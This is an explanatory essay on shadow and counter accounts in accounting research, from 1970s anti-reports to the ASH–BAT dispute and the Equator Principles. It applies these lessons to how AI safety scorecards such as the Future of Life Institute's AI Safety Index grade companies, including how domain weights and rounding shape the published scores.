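# Shadow accounts, counter-accounting and the scorecards that rate AI companies

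## What are silent, shadow and counter accounts?

An external account is an account of an organisation's conduct written by people the organisation does not control. Campaign groups, journalists, local councils and university researchers have all produced them, usually to give a different picture from the one the organisation gives of itself. Thomson, Dey and Russell (2015), in *Activism, Arenas and Accounts in Conflicts over Tobacco Control*, use the term to cover a dozen or so older labels, including social audits, anti-reports and shadow accounts. They add that the people who write them typically belong to, or act for, groups with less power than the organisation, and that these writers want to justify corrective action.

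Vinnari and Laine (2020), in *Counter-Narratives in Accounting Research*, describe accounting as measuring, assessing, processing and communicating both financial and non-financial information. An external account can therefore consist of pollution figures, court records or the testimony of former employees, without any financial figures.

The best-known early examples in Britain date from the 1970s, when Social Audit Ltd and the journalists' collective Counter Information Services published reports on large companies. Accounting scholars began compiling their own accounts in the 1990s. More recently, outside bodies such as the non-profit Future of Life Institute have started grading AI companies on safety. Many of the questions accountants asked about external accounts also apply to these grades.

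A silent account gathers only what an organisation has itself published across its documents. A shadow account draws on sources independent of the organisation, and its authors often set it beside the organisation's own reports under the same headings. A counter account has an openly political aim, such as giving a voice to people whom the organisation has harmed. "Silent" and "shadow" refer to the source of the evidence and "counter" to the author's aim, so one document can be both a shadow account and a counter account. Usage is loose, and Vinnari and Laine, for instance, apply "counter-account" to any information that outsiders produce about an organisation or industry.

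### The faults of voluntary reports

From the mid-1990s, large companies published voluntary reports on their social and environmental record, with no regulator to set the contents. According to Dey and Gibbon in *External Accounts*, critics said that companies left things out, that readers could not rely on what remained, and that managers used the reports to steer the debate about business and the environment. A legal requirement might have helped, but the British government abandoned its already weakened plans for one in 2005 (Dey, 2007, *Developing Silent and Shadow Accounts*).

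Dey describes several gaps between what companies promised and what they delivered. Companies promised a comprehensive picture but then chose what to measure. They had outside firms check their reports, but the accounting researchers Owen and O'Dwyer reviewed a sample of the firms' assurance statements and doubted their independence, questioning how much control management kept over the checking. Companies also invited stakeholders (employees, customers, neighbours and others with an interest in what a company does) to a dialogue, then restricted what they could do in it.

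The dialogue problem illustrates capture, in which an organisation turns a tool of accountability to its own advantage. Stakeholders join a consultation because they expect to influence the company. Dey argues that they may instead teach management which groups are the most troublesome and how to control them.

Better reporting standards seemed unlikely to fix the problems with companies' own reports. Companies already cited two, the AA1000 process standard and the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), to give their reports legitimacy. Researchers who compared the reports with those standards still found serious deficiencies, and some thought the standards reflected managers' interests. This made accounts written by outsiders appealing. Management doesn't control the text of such an account, but whether it is complete and reliable still depends on what evidence exists and how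 carefully the author checks it.

### Building an account

Before collecting evidence, the author has to choose the entity, which is the accountants' term for the subject of an account. Conventional company accounts start from the company, but external accountants have chosen a much wider range of entities. Dey, Russell and Thomson (2010), in *Exploring the Potential of Shadow Accounts in Problematising Institutional Conduct*, found accounts of multinational corporations, single industrial plants, government policies, nation states, river pollution and student poverty. The choice determines which evidence is relevant. Collison and colleagues, for example, wanted to challenge the belief that Anglo-American shareholder capitalism works better than the alternatives. One company's annual reports would not have helped them do that, so they took the nation as their entity and used United Nations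 data to compare infant mortality and income inequality across wealthy countries.

After settling on the entity, the author collects what the organisation has published about itself. An account that uses only this material is a silent account. Gray introduced the idea in 1997, using the pharmaceutical company Glaxo plc, which did not yet publish a social report. He took passages about social and environmental conduct from Glaxo's 1994 annual report and quoted them in a new document under five headings: mission and governance, employees, community, customers, and environment. He chose these headings partly because annual reports typically covered them, and acknowledged that the list was incomplete. The information was "silent" because Glaxo had published it without labelling it as social reporting.

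Dey's definition of a silent account is broader than Gray's example and also includes press releases and marketing campaigns. The method is cheap and quick, and a company will find it awkward to dispute a document made of its own words. However, all of the evidence in Gray's account came from Glaxo. Such a collection can show that a company has published very little about, say, its effect on the environment, but not whether what it has published is true.

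For that, the author needs evidence from elsewhere. Dey defines a shadow account as relevant, readily available public information that people independent of the organisation have produced and published. Dey and colleagues list possible sources: newspapers, workers and former workers, people who live near plants, trade unions, suppliers, public pollution registers, scientific studies, reports by non-governmental organisations (NGOs), court prosecutions, and breaches of health and safety rules. They describe these sources as independent but not necessarily objective. For example, a union in a pay dispute is independent of the employer but not neutral.

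In 2001, Gibson, Gray, Laing and Dey combined the two kinds of evidence in draft accounts of the supermarket chain Tesco and the bank HSBC for 1999–2000. Neither company had yet produced a dedicated social or environmental report. For each, the researchers compiled a silent account from the company's 2000 annual report and a shadow account mainly from British broadsheet newspapers, quoting excerpts and adding very little comment. Both accounts used the headings Gray had used for Glaxo, so a reader could compare what Tesco had published about its employees with what the newspapers had reported about them.

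The shared headings let readers compare the two accounts topic by topic and quickly see where a heading is full on one side and empty on the other. Without them, the author could answer a company's claims about its charitable giving with a story about its suppliers.

The accounts of Tesco and HSBC also had a serious weakness, which Dey, who co-wrote them, acknowledges. The researchers relied mainly on newspaper articles, which may be inaccurate, and they neither verified the stories independently nor marked which were allegations and which were established fact. This created some risk of libel, but Dey was more concerned that it implied a double standard, because the researchers scrutinised the companies' statements but not the newspapers'. Dey and Gibbon repeat the criticism of this "relatively uncritical use" of outside sources, though they still think the paired accounts were compelling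 evidence of how much the companies had left out. That seems fair for omissions, because a newspaper story is enough to show that a topic existed and that the company did not report on it. It is much weaker evidence that the company's version of events was false.

In 2004, Adams took the remaining step of analysing the comparison instead of leaving it to the reader. She studied a company she called "Alpha", which was a chemicals multinational according to 3BL Media, a distributor of corporate news. Unlike Glaxo, Alpha had published social and environmental reports for years. Adams compared its reports for 1993 and 1999 with outside information about the same years from business publications, trade journals, consumer groups, anti-corporate NGOs and newspapers. She verified every outside source independently and judged the company's reports against the principles of AA1000 and the GRI. The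 shortcomings she marked were places where outside evidence conflicted with Alpha's version or revealed something that mattered to stakeholders and that Alpha had not reported.

Adams called the result a "reporting-performance portrayal gap". Alpha presented its 1999 report as an improvement, but she found little evidence that the gap had narrowed in six years. Dey judges her study the most comprehensive of the academic experiments, and on method it clearly is. She checked her sources, while the accounts of Tesco and HSBC relied on unchecked ones. However, she could compare the two sides only where outside information existed, so a topic that neither Alpha nor anyone else had written about would not show up as a gap. Unlike the Tesco and HSBC accounts, hers did not name the company, for legal and intellectual reasons that Dey considers justified, so customers and investors could not act on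 it.

Dey drew on these experiments for a tentative template of eight layers. He asks authors to state their objectives, including how they plan to follow up with the company, and to explain which stakeholders they included or ignored. They should list the sources they used, perhaps also those they rejected, and label allegations as allegations. They should assess how complete both sides' evidence is, possibly with a map of where information was and was not available, and then examine the company's stakeholder dialogue and the quality of its assurance. Finally, they should invite management and stakeholders to respond. Critics were already demanding most of this from companies, and it is hard to see why outside authors should be exempt.

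### Counter-accounting

In *The emancipatory potential of online reporting*, Gallhofer, Haslam and colleagues (2006) developed counter-accounting to cover the work of pressure groups and NGOs, which often aims to change who holds power, a purpose they call "emancipatory". According to Dey, silent and shadow accounts aim to fill gaps in information and meet criteria such as completeness and verifiability, while counter accounts are tools for educating and empowering stakeholders and for challenging dominant social forces.

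Gallhofer and colleagues examined counter-accounting on the web, which had made it far cheaper for a small group to publish against a large company. They used a survey of websites, a questionnaire and a case study, and found that pressure groups were realising some of the potential of online counter-accounting but leaving a good deal unused. They also saw threats to further progress. Prem Sikka (2006), in *The internet and possibilities for counter accounts*, was less enthusiastic about the technology and argued that its influence depends on the social and political context. Gallhofer, Haslam and colleagues (2006) largely accepted this in *Response to Prem Sikka's reflections on the internet*, and described the internet as another site of struggle, whose benefits nobody should take for granted.

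In 2003 the environmental group Friends of the Earth published a counter account of the oil company Shell. The group presented it as a review of Shell's 2002 social report and imitated that report's design. Only two of its 28 pages dealt with Shell's claims. The rest consisted mostly of short narratives about communities living with Shell's operations, some with quotations from residents, and did not survey the company's activities as a whole. Dey thought the group was right to call Shell's report selective, but considered the group's own report arguably even more selective. He also allowed that such a report might be perfectly legitimate, provided readers take it as investigative journalism or counter-propaganda and not as a systematic account.

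### Four types of external account

Thomson and colleagues sort external accounts by what their authors are trying to change. They distinguish four types.

| Type | Target | Evidence | Change sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | Specific conduct of an organisation | New evidence of conduct, its consequences or breaches of rules, gathered systematically | Reform within the existing rules |
| Partisan | A particular practice, organisation or part of the rules | Selective evidence of harm, mixed with personal stories and moral appeal | Loss of legitimacy for the practice or organisation |
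| Contra-governing | The system of rules as a whole | Expert evidence against the ideas on which the system rests | Replacement of the system |
| Dialogic | An organisation or system in which some groups have no voice | Many accounts from different parties, including the organisation's own | A new form of governing that all parties work out together |

The simplest systematic account might be a set of emission figures that a campaigner sends to an environmental regulator, which already has the power to act and lacks only the evidence. Dey and Gibbon also put the studies of Glaxo, Tesco, HSBC and Alpha in this category, because they were meant to make existing forms of accountability work better. They class the Friends of the Earth report on Shell as partisan. Partisan accounts often include statistics too, but their material is chosen for readers who might boycott a product or sell their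 shares. Collison and his colleagues' comparison of infant mortality across wealthy countries is contra-governing, because no single company or ministry could have fixed what they objected to.

Unlike the others, the dialogic type describes a process more than a document. The parties use the various accounts as a starting point for finding out where they disagree and where they might cooperate. This type may also be more of an ideal than a practice. Dey and Gibbon call it "more idealised" and leave it out of their table. When Thomson and colleagues classified the accounts that an anti-smoking charity produced between 1999 and 2010, they found examples of every type except this one.

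An author's choice of type depends on tactics as well as convictions, and it can change as a dispute develops. Thomson and colleagues cite research by O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer on NGOs and the Equator Principles, a voluntary code on the social and environmental risks of projects that banks finance. The NGOs began with accounts that named and shamed individual banks in the media. Once the banks were ready to negotiate, the NGOs switched to more systematic and less confrontational accounts.

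An account can fit the typology even if its author doesn't deserve a hearing. Dey and colleagues point out that external accountants select themselves and write to their own standards, and that powerful interests could produce shadow accounts just as easily as campaigners for the weak. They also worry that a well-meaning author may replace one dominant story with another. They propose dialogue as a remedy, an idea they take from the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, and say an author should widen the range of people who get to tell the story. This is attractive in principle, but the organisation would have to take part and agree not to abuse its greater power, which is a lot to expect. Dey and colleagues accept that such dialogue would need institutions to make it possible.

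### The concept today

Recent surveys define the field broadly. *Counter accounts, accountability and governance* (Himick and Vinnari, 2023) defines counter accounts as alternative representations of the activities and impacts of organisations, industries or governance regimes, meant to flag abuses of power and help put them right. The older distinctions remain, however. A 2026 handbook on environmental accountability has a chapter on all three forms, *Silent, shadow and counter accounting* by Boyce. The next chapter, *Counter accounting* by Tregidga, Rodrigue and Laine, covers counter-accounting alone and examines how it challenges ordinary ideas of what accounting is.

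Boyce criticises the habit of treating reporting as accountability, as if a company had done its duty once it published its profit figures and, nowadays, a sustainability report. He suggests that silent, shadow and counter accounts may help move towards deeper forms of accountability because they include other perspectives and do not treat the company's report as the standard.

But the case for external accounts rests on a similar assumption. In 2007 Dey set out reasons for compiling silent and shadow accounts, and he followed accountability theory in supposing that more and better information may bring more accountability. In 2023 Himick and Vinnari reviewed what research on counter accounts had established about that link and found that most authors had either ignored it or taken it for granted.

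## What did earlier external accounts change?

The early British record gives little support to the idea that organisations become more accountable once outsiders publish better information about them. Social Audit Ltd tested this idea most directly. In the 1970s it produced five long reports on how particular organisations treated employees, consumers, local communities and the environment. One aim was to set precedents for companies to disclose more "hard information" about what they do and why, according to its 1976 report on the manufacturer Avon Rubber, quoted by Dey and Gibbon.

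Social Audit asked each organisation to cooperate fully. Only Avon Rubber agreed, and it withdrew after Social Audit had finished the draft. Managers mostly ignored the published reports, particularly when the findings were unwelcome. Social Audit also tried to get shareholders to act, but got little response even from groups that professed a social conscience. The reports were long and hard to verify, which probably limited their effect.

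Counter Information Services was much more hostile. Between 1971 and 1984 its Marxist journalists published "Anti-Reports" on prominent companies in controversial businesses, including the mining company Rio Tinto-Zinc. They set workers' descriptions of their conditions beside each company's public statements, and added photographs and emotive language. Dey and Gibbon say the technique was meant to create a powerful dissonance in the reader's mind, but they name no company that changed its conduct in response.

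By the mid-1980s British industry was shrinking, and some local authorities carried out plant closure audits, which estimated what a closure would cost the local economy and community through higher unemployment. The councils wanted to justify intervention to reverse the closures, and also to change the government's industrial policy, but they failed to reverse any closures.

Timing may have been part of the problem, since the companies had already made their decisions. Dey and Gibbon draw attention to timing in a later Scottish case. Cooper and colleagues published evidence on student poverty during a consultation on plans for financing higher education, and presented it through parliamentary procedures. An account published before a decision can still influence it, although Dey and Gibbon don't say whether this one changed the plans.

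They conclude that most external accounts, of whatever type, have failed to bring about change despite compelling evidence. They call this conclusion "rather vague" and cite a 1996 book by Gray and colleagues for it, so it probably draws heavily on the experience of the 1970s and 1980s.

### ASH and British American Tobacco

The fullest later study, by Thomson and colleagues, follows Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a British public health charity that the Royal College of Physicians founded in 1971. In 2010 ASH had ten staff and an income of £0.95 million. The researchers collected 416 documents from its website, dating from 1999 to 2010. They separated external accounts, which typically presented research evidence, from other activism such as protests, lobbying and media stunts. Where ASH claimed to have changed a law or a code, they looked for outside confirmation.

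The study picked ASH from a shortlist of five campaign organisations, partly because there was already evidence that its campaigns had worked. It can therefore show how a successful campaigner uses external accounts, but not how often such accounts succeed.

Thomson and colleagues give most space to ASH's dispute with British American Tobacco (BAT). In 2002 BAT published its first social report, which it claimed followed the AA1000 and GRI standards. ASH replied the same year with two accounts. It copied the format of BAT's report, compared the contents with the standards BAT had cited, and listed missing or incomplete disclosures. It also argued that BAT had failed to identify its most important stakeholders. BAT had invited ASH to join its stakeholder dialogue, but ASH refused, saying there were "virtually no areas" where the two could find common cause.

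These first accounts were fairly moderate. According to Thomson and colleagues, they implied that better voluntary reporting and auditing could deal with the problem, and they relied on regulators and others to act once they had the evidence. Although ASH had criticised BAT's first social report in the language of accounting and auditing, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants gave it the 2003 award for the best first-time social report. A year later the association commended BAT for its use of electronic communications. BAT also presented its inclusion in the Dow Jones and Standard & Poor's sustainability indices as independent proof of its responsibility. ASH objected that the awards and listings took no account of BAT's core business.

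ASH published seven more accounts by 2010, most of which dealt more with BAT's conduct and the law than with its reporting. Thomson and colleagues list 56 tobacco issues on which ASH campaigned, from child labour to asthma, and show how many ASH raised in its accounts of BAT each year.

| Year | Title | Main subject | Issues raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | *The other report to society* and *BAT social report revisited* | BAT's social report and how BAT produced it | 44 |
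| 2003 | *The tobacco industry, ETS and the hospitality industry* | Lobbying against a proposed smoking ban | 21 |
| 2004 | *Big Wheeze* | BAT's social responsibility work and UK company law | 40 |
| 2005 | *BAT in its own words* | BAT's social responsibility work and UK corporate governance | 38 |
| 2006 | *Exporting Misery* | Effects on developing countries | 27 |
| 2007 | *You've got to be kidding* | Marketing in developing countries | 13 |
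| 2008 | *BAT's African Footprint* | Social and environmental effects in Africa | 35 |
| 2010 | *The Smoke filled room* | Lobbying on UK health policy | 33 |

ASH wrote the 2004 account with Christian Aid and Friends of the Earth. The three groups told the government to stop pretending that voluntary agreements were enough. They wanted a law requiring all UK companies to report every year on the significant harm their operations and products caused, in a form that independent certifiers could check. They also wanted directors to have new legal duties to reduce that harm. In 2005 the groups quoted BAT's own words against it, including an internal description of social reporting as "air cover from criticism while improvements are being made". Thomson and colleagues class these accounts as increasingly partisan, and find that by 2005 they also included elements of an attack on the whole system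 of corporate governance.

The 2007 account was the narrowest of the series, and it is the only one after which Thomson and colleagues record a concession from BAT. ASH gathered evidence of marketing to young people in developing countries, compared it with codes of conduct, including BAT's own, and challenged BAT to respond at its annual general meeting. BAT admitted that some practices had breached its International Marketing Standards and promised an enquiry. It probably helped that BAT could hardly dispute its own standard and that the question came up in front of its shareholders. Still, this is one episode, and Thomson and colleagues don't report what the enquiry found.

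Otherwise, BAT's position hardly changed between 2002 and 2010. It denied ASH's charges, said it complied with laws and codes, and questioned the right of groups like ASH to interfere with personal and corporate freedom. The dispute was still unresolved when the study ended.

Thomson and colleagues noticed that ASH produced no dialogic accounts and made little use of external accounts of any type when a conflict was close to resolution. At that stage it relied on lobbying, scientific research, education, voluntary charters, practical guides and formal participation in policy-making. External accounts seem to have been more useful for starting and sustaining an argument than for settling one. The lack of dialogue was partly ASH's own choice, since it had turned down BAT's invitation, though the risk of capture made that defensible.

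Thomson and colleagues believe that ASH's campaigning as a whole helped to bring about significant changes in tobacco control. Their examples of change from the wider movement, such as the UK's ban on smoking in public places, came through legislation rather than voluntary action by tobacco companies. That fits ASH's shift from criticising BAT's report to demanding new laws.

Thomson and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown what effect the accounts had on their own. ASH never relied on an account alone. For example, it released its report on BAT in Africa with a campaign video, a Facebook page, press releases, photographs and direct lobbying at the annual general meeting. The evidence comes from a single case and from ASH's own website, with some outside checks. Thomson and colleagues did not interview BAT's managers or government ministers, who could have told them whether any of the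 nine accounts had influenced a decision.

### Banks and the Equator Principles

For *The structuration of issue-based fields*, O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer did interview the targets. They spoke to senior people at nine NGOs and ten banks about project finance, in which a bank lends money for a single large installation, such as a dam, mine or pipeline, and relies on its revenue for repayment.

Since the 1990s, NGOs had been criticizing banks over the damage these projects caused. In 1995 Friends of the Earth US campaigned against Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley over their financial links with the Three Gorges Dam in China. In 2000 Rainforest Action Network began a four-year campaign against Citigroup that included customer boycotts. In the Collevecchio Declaration of January 2003, a coalition of NGOs asked banks to consider environmental and social concerns in all their operations and to be accountable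 for the results.

Some of the banks had already begun working on an answer by October 2002, when ABN Amro, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB met in London with the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank Group that lends to private business. NGOs had campaigned against all four banks, which later acknowledged that this had made them look harder at their project lending. Bankers worried about boycotts, shareholder activism and lawsuits. In June 2003 ten banks launched the Equator Principles, a voluntary code for projects of $50 million or more. A bank that adopts the code sorts projects by environmental and social risk, makes sure someone assesses the likely harm and consults local people, and refuses to lend to clients who won't comply.

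BankTrack, the NGOs' network for monitoring banks, describes the Principles as a direct response to campaigning. Campaigners have an interest in saying so, but the bankers largely agreed. Their agreement is better evidence of influence than anything in the study of ASH, although it concerns the campaigns as a whole, including boycotts, not just the NGOs' published accounts.

In their response, the banks treated harm to communities as a credit risk, because a project that runs into serious environmental or social trouble may not repay its loan. They limited their code, the Equator Principles, to project finance, which made up less than 5 per cent of commercial banks' activities. In Rainforest Action Network's *Collective NGO Analysis of the Equator Principles* (2003), eight groups applauded the effort but declined to endorse the result, which they thought fell far short of the Collevecchio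 Declaration.

After the launch, the NGOs partly replaced naming and shaming with negotiation. They and the banks held annual meetings and set up small working groups on matters such as disclosure, while BankTrack went on publishing critical reports and a list of "dodgy deals". When the NGOs asked for a mechanism through which the banks would answer to the people their projects affected, the banks refused, citing commercial confidentiality and saying that no bank had the right to tell another how to run its business. In an earlier study of the NGOs' side, *Stakeholder perspectives on a financial sector legitimation process* (2009), O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer found that campaigners first granted the banks' project lending a nominal legitimacy, which then eroded, largely because the campaigners saw too little accountability.

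The banks conceded more on reporting. When they revised the Principles in 2006, they committed to publishing at least the number of deals they had screened and the risk category of each. BankTrack's coordinator claimed that this minimum would not have existed without the NGOs' recommendations. In 2007 BankTrack checked the banks that had joined before that year and found that 40 per cent fell short of the minimum, 19 per cent met it and 40 per cent exceeded it. The banks then made reporting a condition of membership, and by 2008 most of them met the basic requirement.

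BankTrack's check is probably the best example in this literature of an external account contributing to a specific change. Like ASH in 2007, BankTrack measured its targets against a rule they had accepted. It also had allies among the banks. The 10 to 15 most active ones wanted a stricter rule because they were annoyed that others had adopted the Principles for publicity and done little else.

The Principles spread quickly, from ten banks in 2003 to sixty by June 2008, in large part because banks finance projects together. An average project finance deal involves 10 to 15 banks. Once the leading lenders had adopted the code, a bank that stayed out risked exclusion from their deals. One French banker told O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer that his colleagues on the lending side wanted to join because "the market is asking for it". The NGOs therefore didn't need a separate campaign against every bank.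 ASH had no comparable way to spread one tobacco company's concession to the others.

It is much less clear what the Principles did for people living near the dams and pipelines. One banker said that his bank and others had turned down loans because projects did not comply. But *Social accountability and the finance sector* (O'Sullivan, 2010) found that NGOs were still asking for more concrete evidence of benefits five years after the launch. O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer concluded that "socially accountable" finance was a new and ambiguous idea, which let the banks capture it to some extent and define it to suit themselves. When the banks agreed a fourth edition of the Principles in 2019, BankTrack and other groups said it contained "no meaningful improvements", the Law Gazette reported.

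The banks could meet some of their critics' demands and keep lending. BAT had less room to compromise, because ASH wanted to eliminate the harm from tobacco and described BAT's relationship with public health as a "zero-sum game". This difference may explain the two targets' reactions better than the quality of the accounts does.

### Which account do people believe?

In *Speaking truth to power*, Tregidga (2017) studied a shadow report that a social movement organisation published during a long campaign against a company. Tregidga interviewed the people who prepared the report and senior managers at the company, and believes this was the first study to examine a shadow report's preparation, distribution and perceived effects from both sides. The analysis draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that power helps determine what a society accepts as knowledge. Tregidga questions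 the standing of corporate accounts as "truth" compared with shadow accounts, and concludes that power relations are fundamental to what a shadow report can achieve.

If that is right, an author can check every fact and still lose to a company's glossier document. BAT's prize fits this reading, because a consultant had verified BAT's report and the report claimed to follow recognised standards, whereas ASH was a declared opponent. The Equator Principles may also have benefited from resting on the policies of the IFC, with which the banks already did business. However, Tregidga studied a single case and asked people about the events several years later, when both sides knew how the campaign had gone.

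A company can also sue over an unwelcome account. In 2007 the Save Happy Valley Coalition published a satirical environmental report on Solid Energy, a coal company owned by the New Zealand government, whose expansion plans it opposed. Mines and Communities' *Solid evidence* (2007) called the report "arguably a minor masterpiece" of satire. According to Burton's *Solid Spoof*, Solid Energy at first tried to suppress the whole report and sought damages for defamation and injurious falsehood, but later asked only for the removal of its trademarked logo. The judge ordered the coalition to remove the company's name and logo from the cover, and the coalition then reissued the report.

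## How do AI safety scorecards arrive at their grades?

Outsiders who grade AI companies on safety reduce their evidence to a letter or a percentage, whereas campaigners against tobacco companies and banks mostly published theirs as prose. Readers of a scorecard therefore need to know how the evidence became a grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on a panel of experts. SaferAI, a French risk-management non-profit, has its own researchers score company documents against a checklist. Zach Stein-Perlman scored companies by himself for the website AI Lab Watch.

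### Safety frameworks

All three assess companies' safety frameworks, and SaferAI now assesses nothing else. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will identify and manage severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons or a loss of human control. METR, an AI research group, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many companies promised to publish one. Twelve had done so when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks for SaferAI, and six other signatories had not.

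Most frameworks use if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability and a threshold for it, tests its models, and promises certain safeguards if a model crosses the threshold. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development at the "Critical" threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

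These documents were voluntary at first but now have some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Index is the fourth since November 2024. It covers nine companies. The institute chose them for the capability of their models, their continued investment and their location, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

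| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks; user privacy; serious incidents; military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling future systems; published safety research |
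| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; whistleblower protection |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure of how models should behave; incident reporting; lobbying on safety laws |

Most of the evidence is public. The institute's staff gathered companies' technical reports and policies, interviews with executives, results on outside safety tests and press investigations, up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing policies and the independence of outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

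One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company answered the survey, so a company that ignores the survey can lose credit as well as the chance to supply evidence. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. That is an odd test of openness, because a company could disclose everything and still disagree with the statement.

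Seven outside experts did the grading: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Yi Zeng, Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur. Most are academics in machine learning or AI governance, and Revanur runs a youth campaign for AI regulation. Each read the evidence for the domains they knew best and gave every company a letter grade in each one. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then took the plain average of the six domain scores.

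The grading sheets define each grade in absolute terms, so in principle every company could get an A. An A in existential safety requires a comprehensive strategy with "quantitative safeguards". The institute found no public quantitative safety plan at any of the nine companies, so none of them could get an A if reviewers followed the scale literally.

Reviewers did not always follow the grading scale. On the scale for safety frameworks, a company with no credible framework gets an F. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have not published a framework, but reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D- as some credit for their dedicated safety teams.

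Reviewers also had no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, because the institute wanted them to emphasise whatever they considered most critical. This makes sense when the evidence varies so much, but it can lead to uneven treatment. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all pursued defence work, but reviewers explicitly weighed military use only in Anthropic's grade. Readers can't tell how much this lowered Anthropic's grade, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

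| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
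| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

Existential safety was the weakest domain. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" but ranked them above the rest for their research and their support for outside researchers. In risk assessment, no company had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether the model makes people better at causing serious harm. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of their safety tests.

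The reviewers were also unhappy that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development in certain circumstances. In the second, it wrote only that its response "may involve" doing so, and the institute found no such commitment in the third.

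### Working out Anthropic's grade

The Future of Life Institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus takes off 0.3. Anthropic's six letters therefore become 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 15.3 ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. The difference comes from rounding, since each domain letter represents the average of several reviewers' grades, which may fall between two letters. The institute seems to round down. For all nine companies, the published score is higher than the average of the company's letters, and Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ it received.

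The rounding matters most near the grade boundaries. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. If the institute had rounded overall scores to the nearest letter, only Mistral would have failed, and the Index would have lost one of its headline findings, that the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. The rounding doesn't affect the order of the companies, but some of the gaps are tiny. Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, although averaging their published letter grades would put Alibaba Cloud first.

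The choice of domains has a larger effect. Without existential safety, Anthropic's letters average 14.0 ÷ 5 = 2.8, a B-. If existential safety counted for half the total, Anthropic would get 2.05, a C. The evidence and the reviewers' judgements are the same in all three calculations.

A plain average gives each of the six domains a weight of one sixth, so the institute sets the weights when it chooses the domains. It acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address existential risk strategy, and says it included existential safety as a domain because experts consider such planning urgent. That is reasonable, but a reader who thinks the risk is remote has grounds to look at the other five grades separately. Removing existential safety would raise the averages of the top three companies' letter grades without changing their order.

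Weighting the domains equally also makes an indicator count for more in a domain that has fewer of them. If a reviewer gives all indicators within a domain the same weight, each of the four in existential safety counts two and a half times as much as each of the ten in information sharing.

### What the Index cannot see

The most serious limit is that the Future of Life Institute cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Adams checked every outside source in her study of Alpha, but much of the evidence about an AI company's internal tests exists only in the company's own reports and survey answers. A company that exaggerated its testing could get a better grade than it deserved. This probably affects the highest-ranked companies most, since they publish the most about themselves.

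A company can also get a low grade because it discloses little, even if its practices are good. The institute says that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and reviewers had this trouble with whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation either. All three companies got an F for governance, which is fair if the grade measures public accountability but is weak evidence of how they treat staff who raise concerns.

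To reduce the problem, the institute chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. As a result, it left out some important practices. For instance, it does not grade how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

The domain on current harms draws on a narrower range of evidence than its name suggests. Four of its nine indicators are standard safety benchmarks, and one reviewer regarded passing them as "basic functionality". Reviewers also considered lawsuits over suicides and reports that people had used xAI's Grok to create sexual images of minors. The institute still expects the domain to understate the extent of harm, because some effects, such as those on education or the concentration of power, are hard to measure and compare.

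### SaferAI's ratings

*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes SaferAI's first ratings, in which a company needed more than 4 out of 5 for its risk management to count as "strong", and none scored that high. SaferAI based these ratings on everything a company had published, including research papers. It later rated only safety frameworks, partly because a research paper may describe a one-off experiment while a framework is a continuing commitment, and partly because large companies publish more and might score higher for that reason alone.

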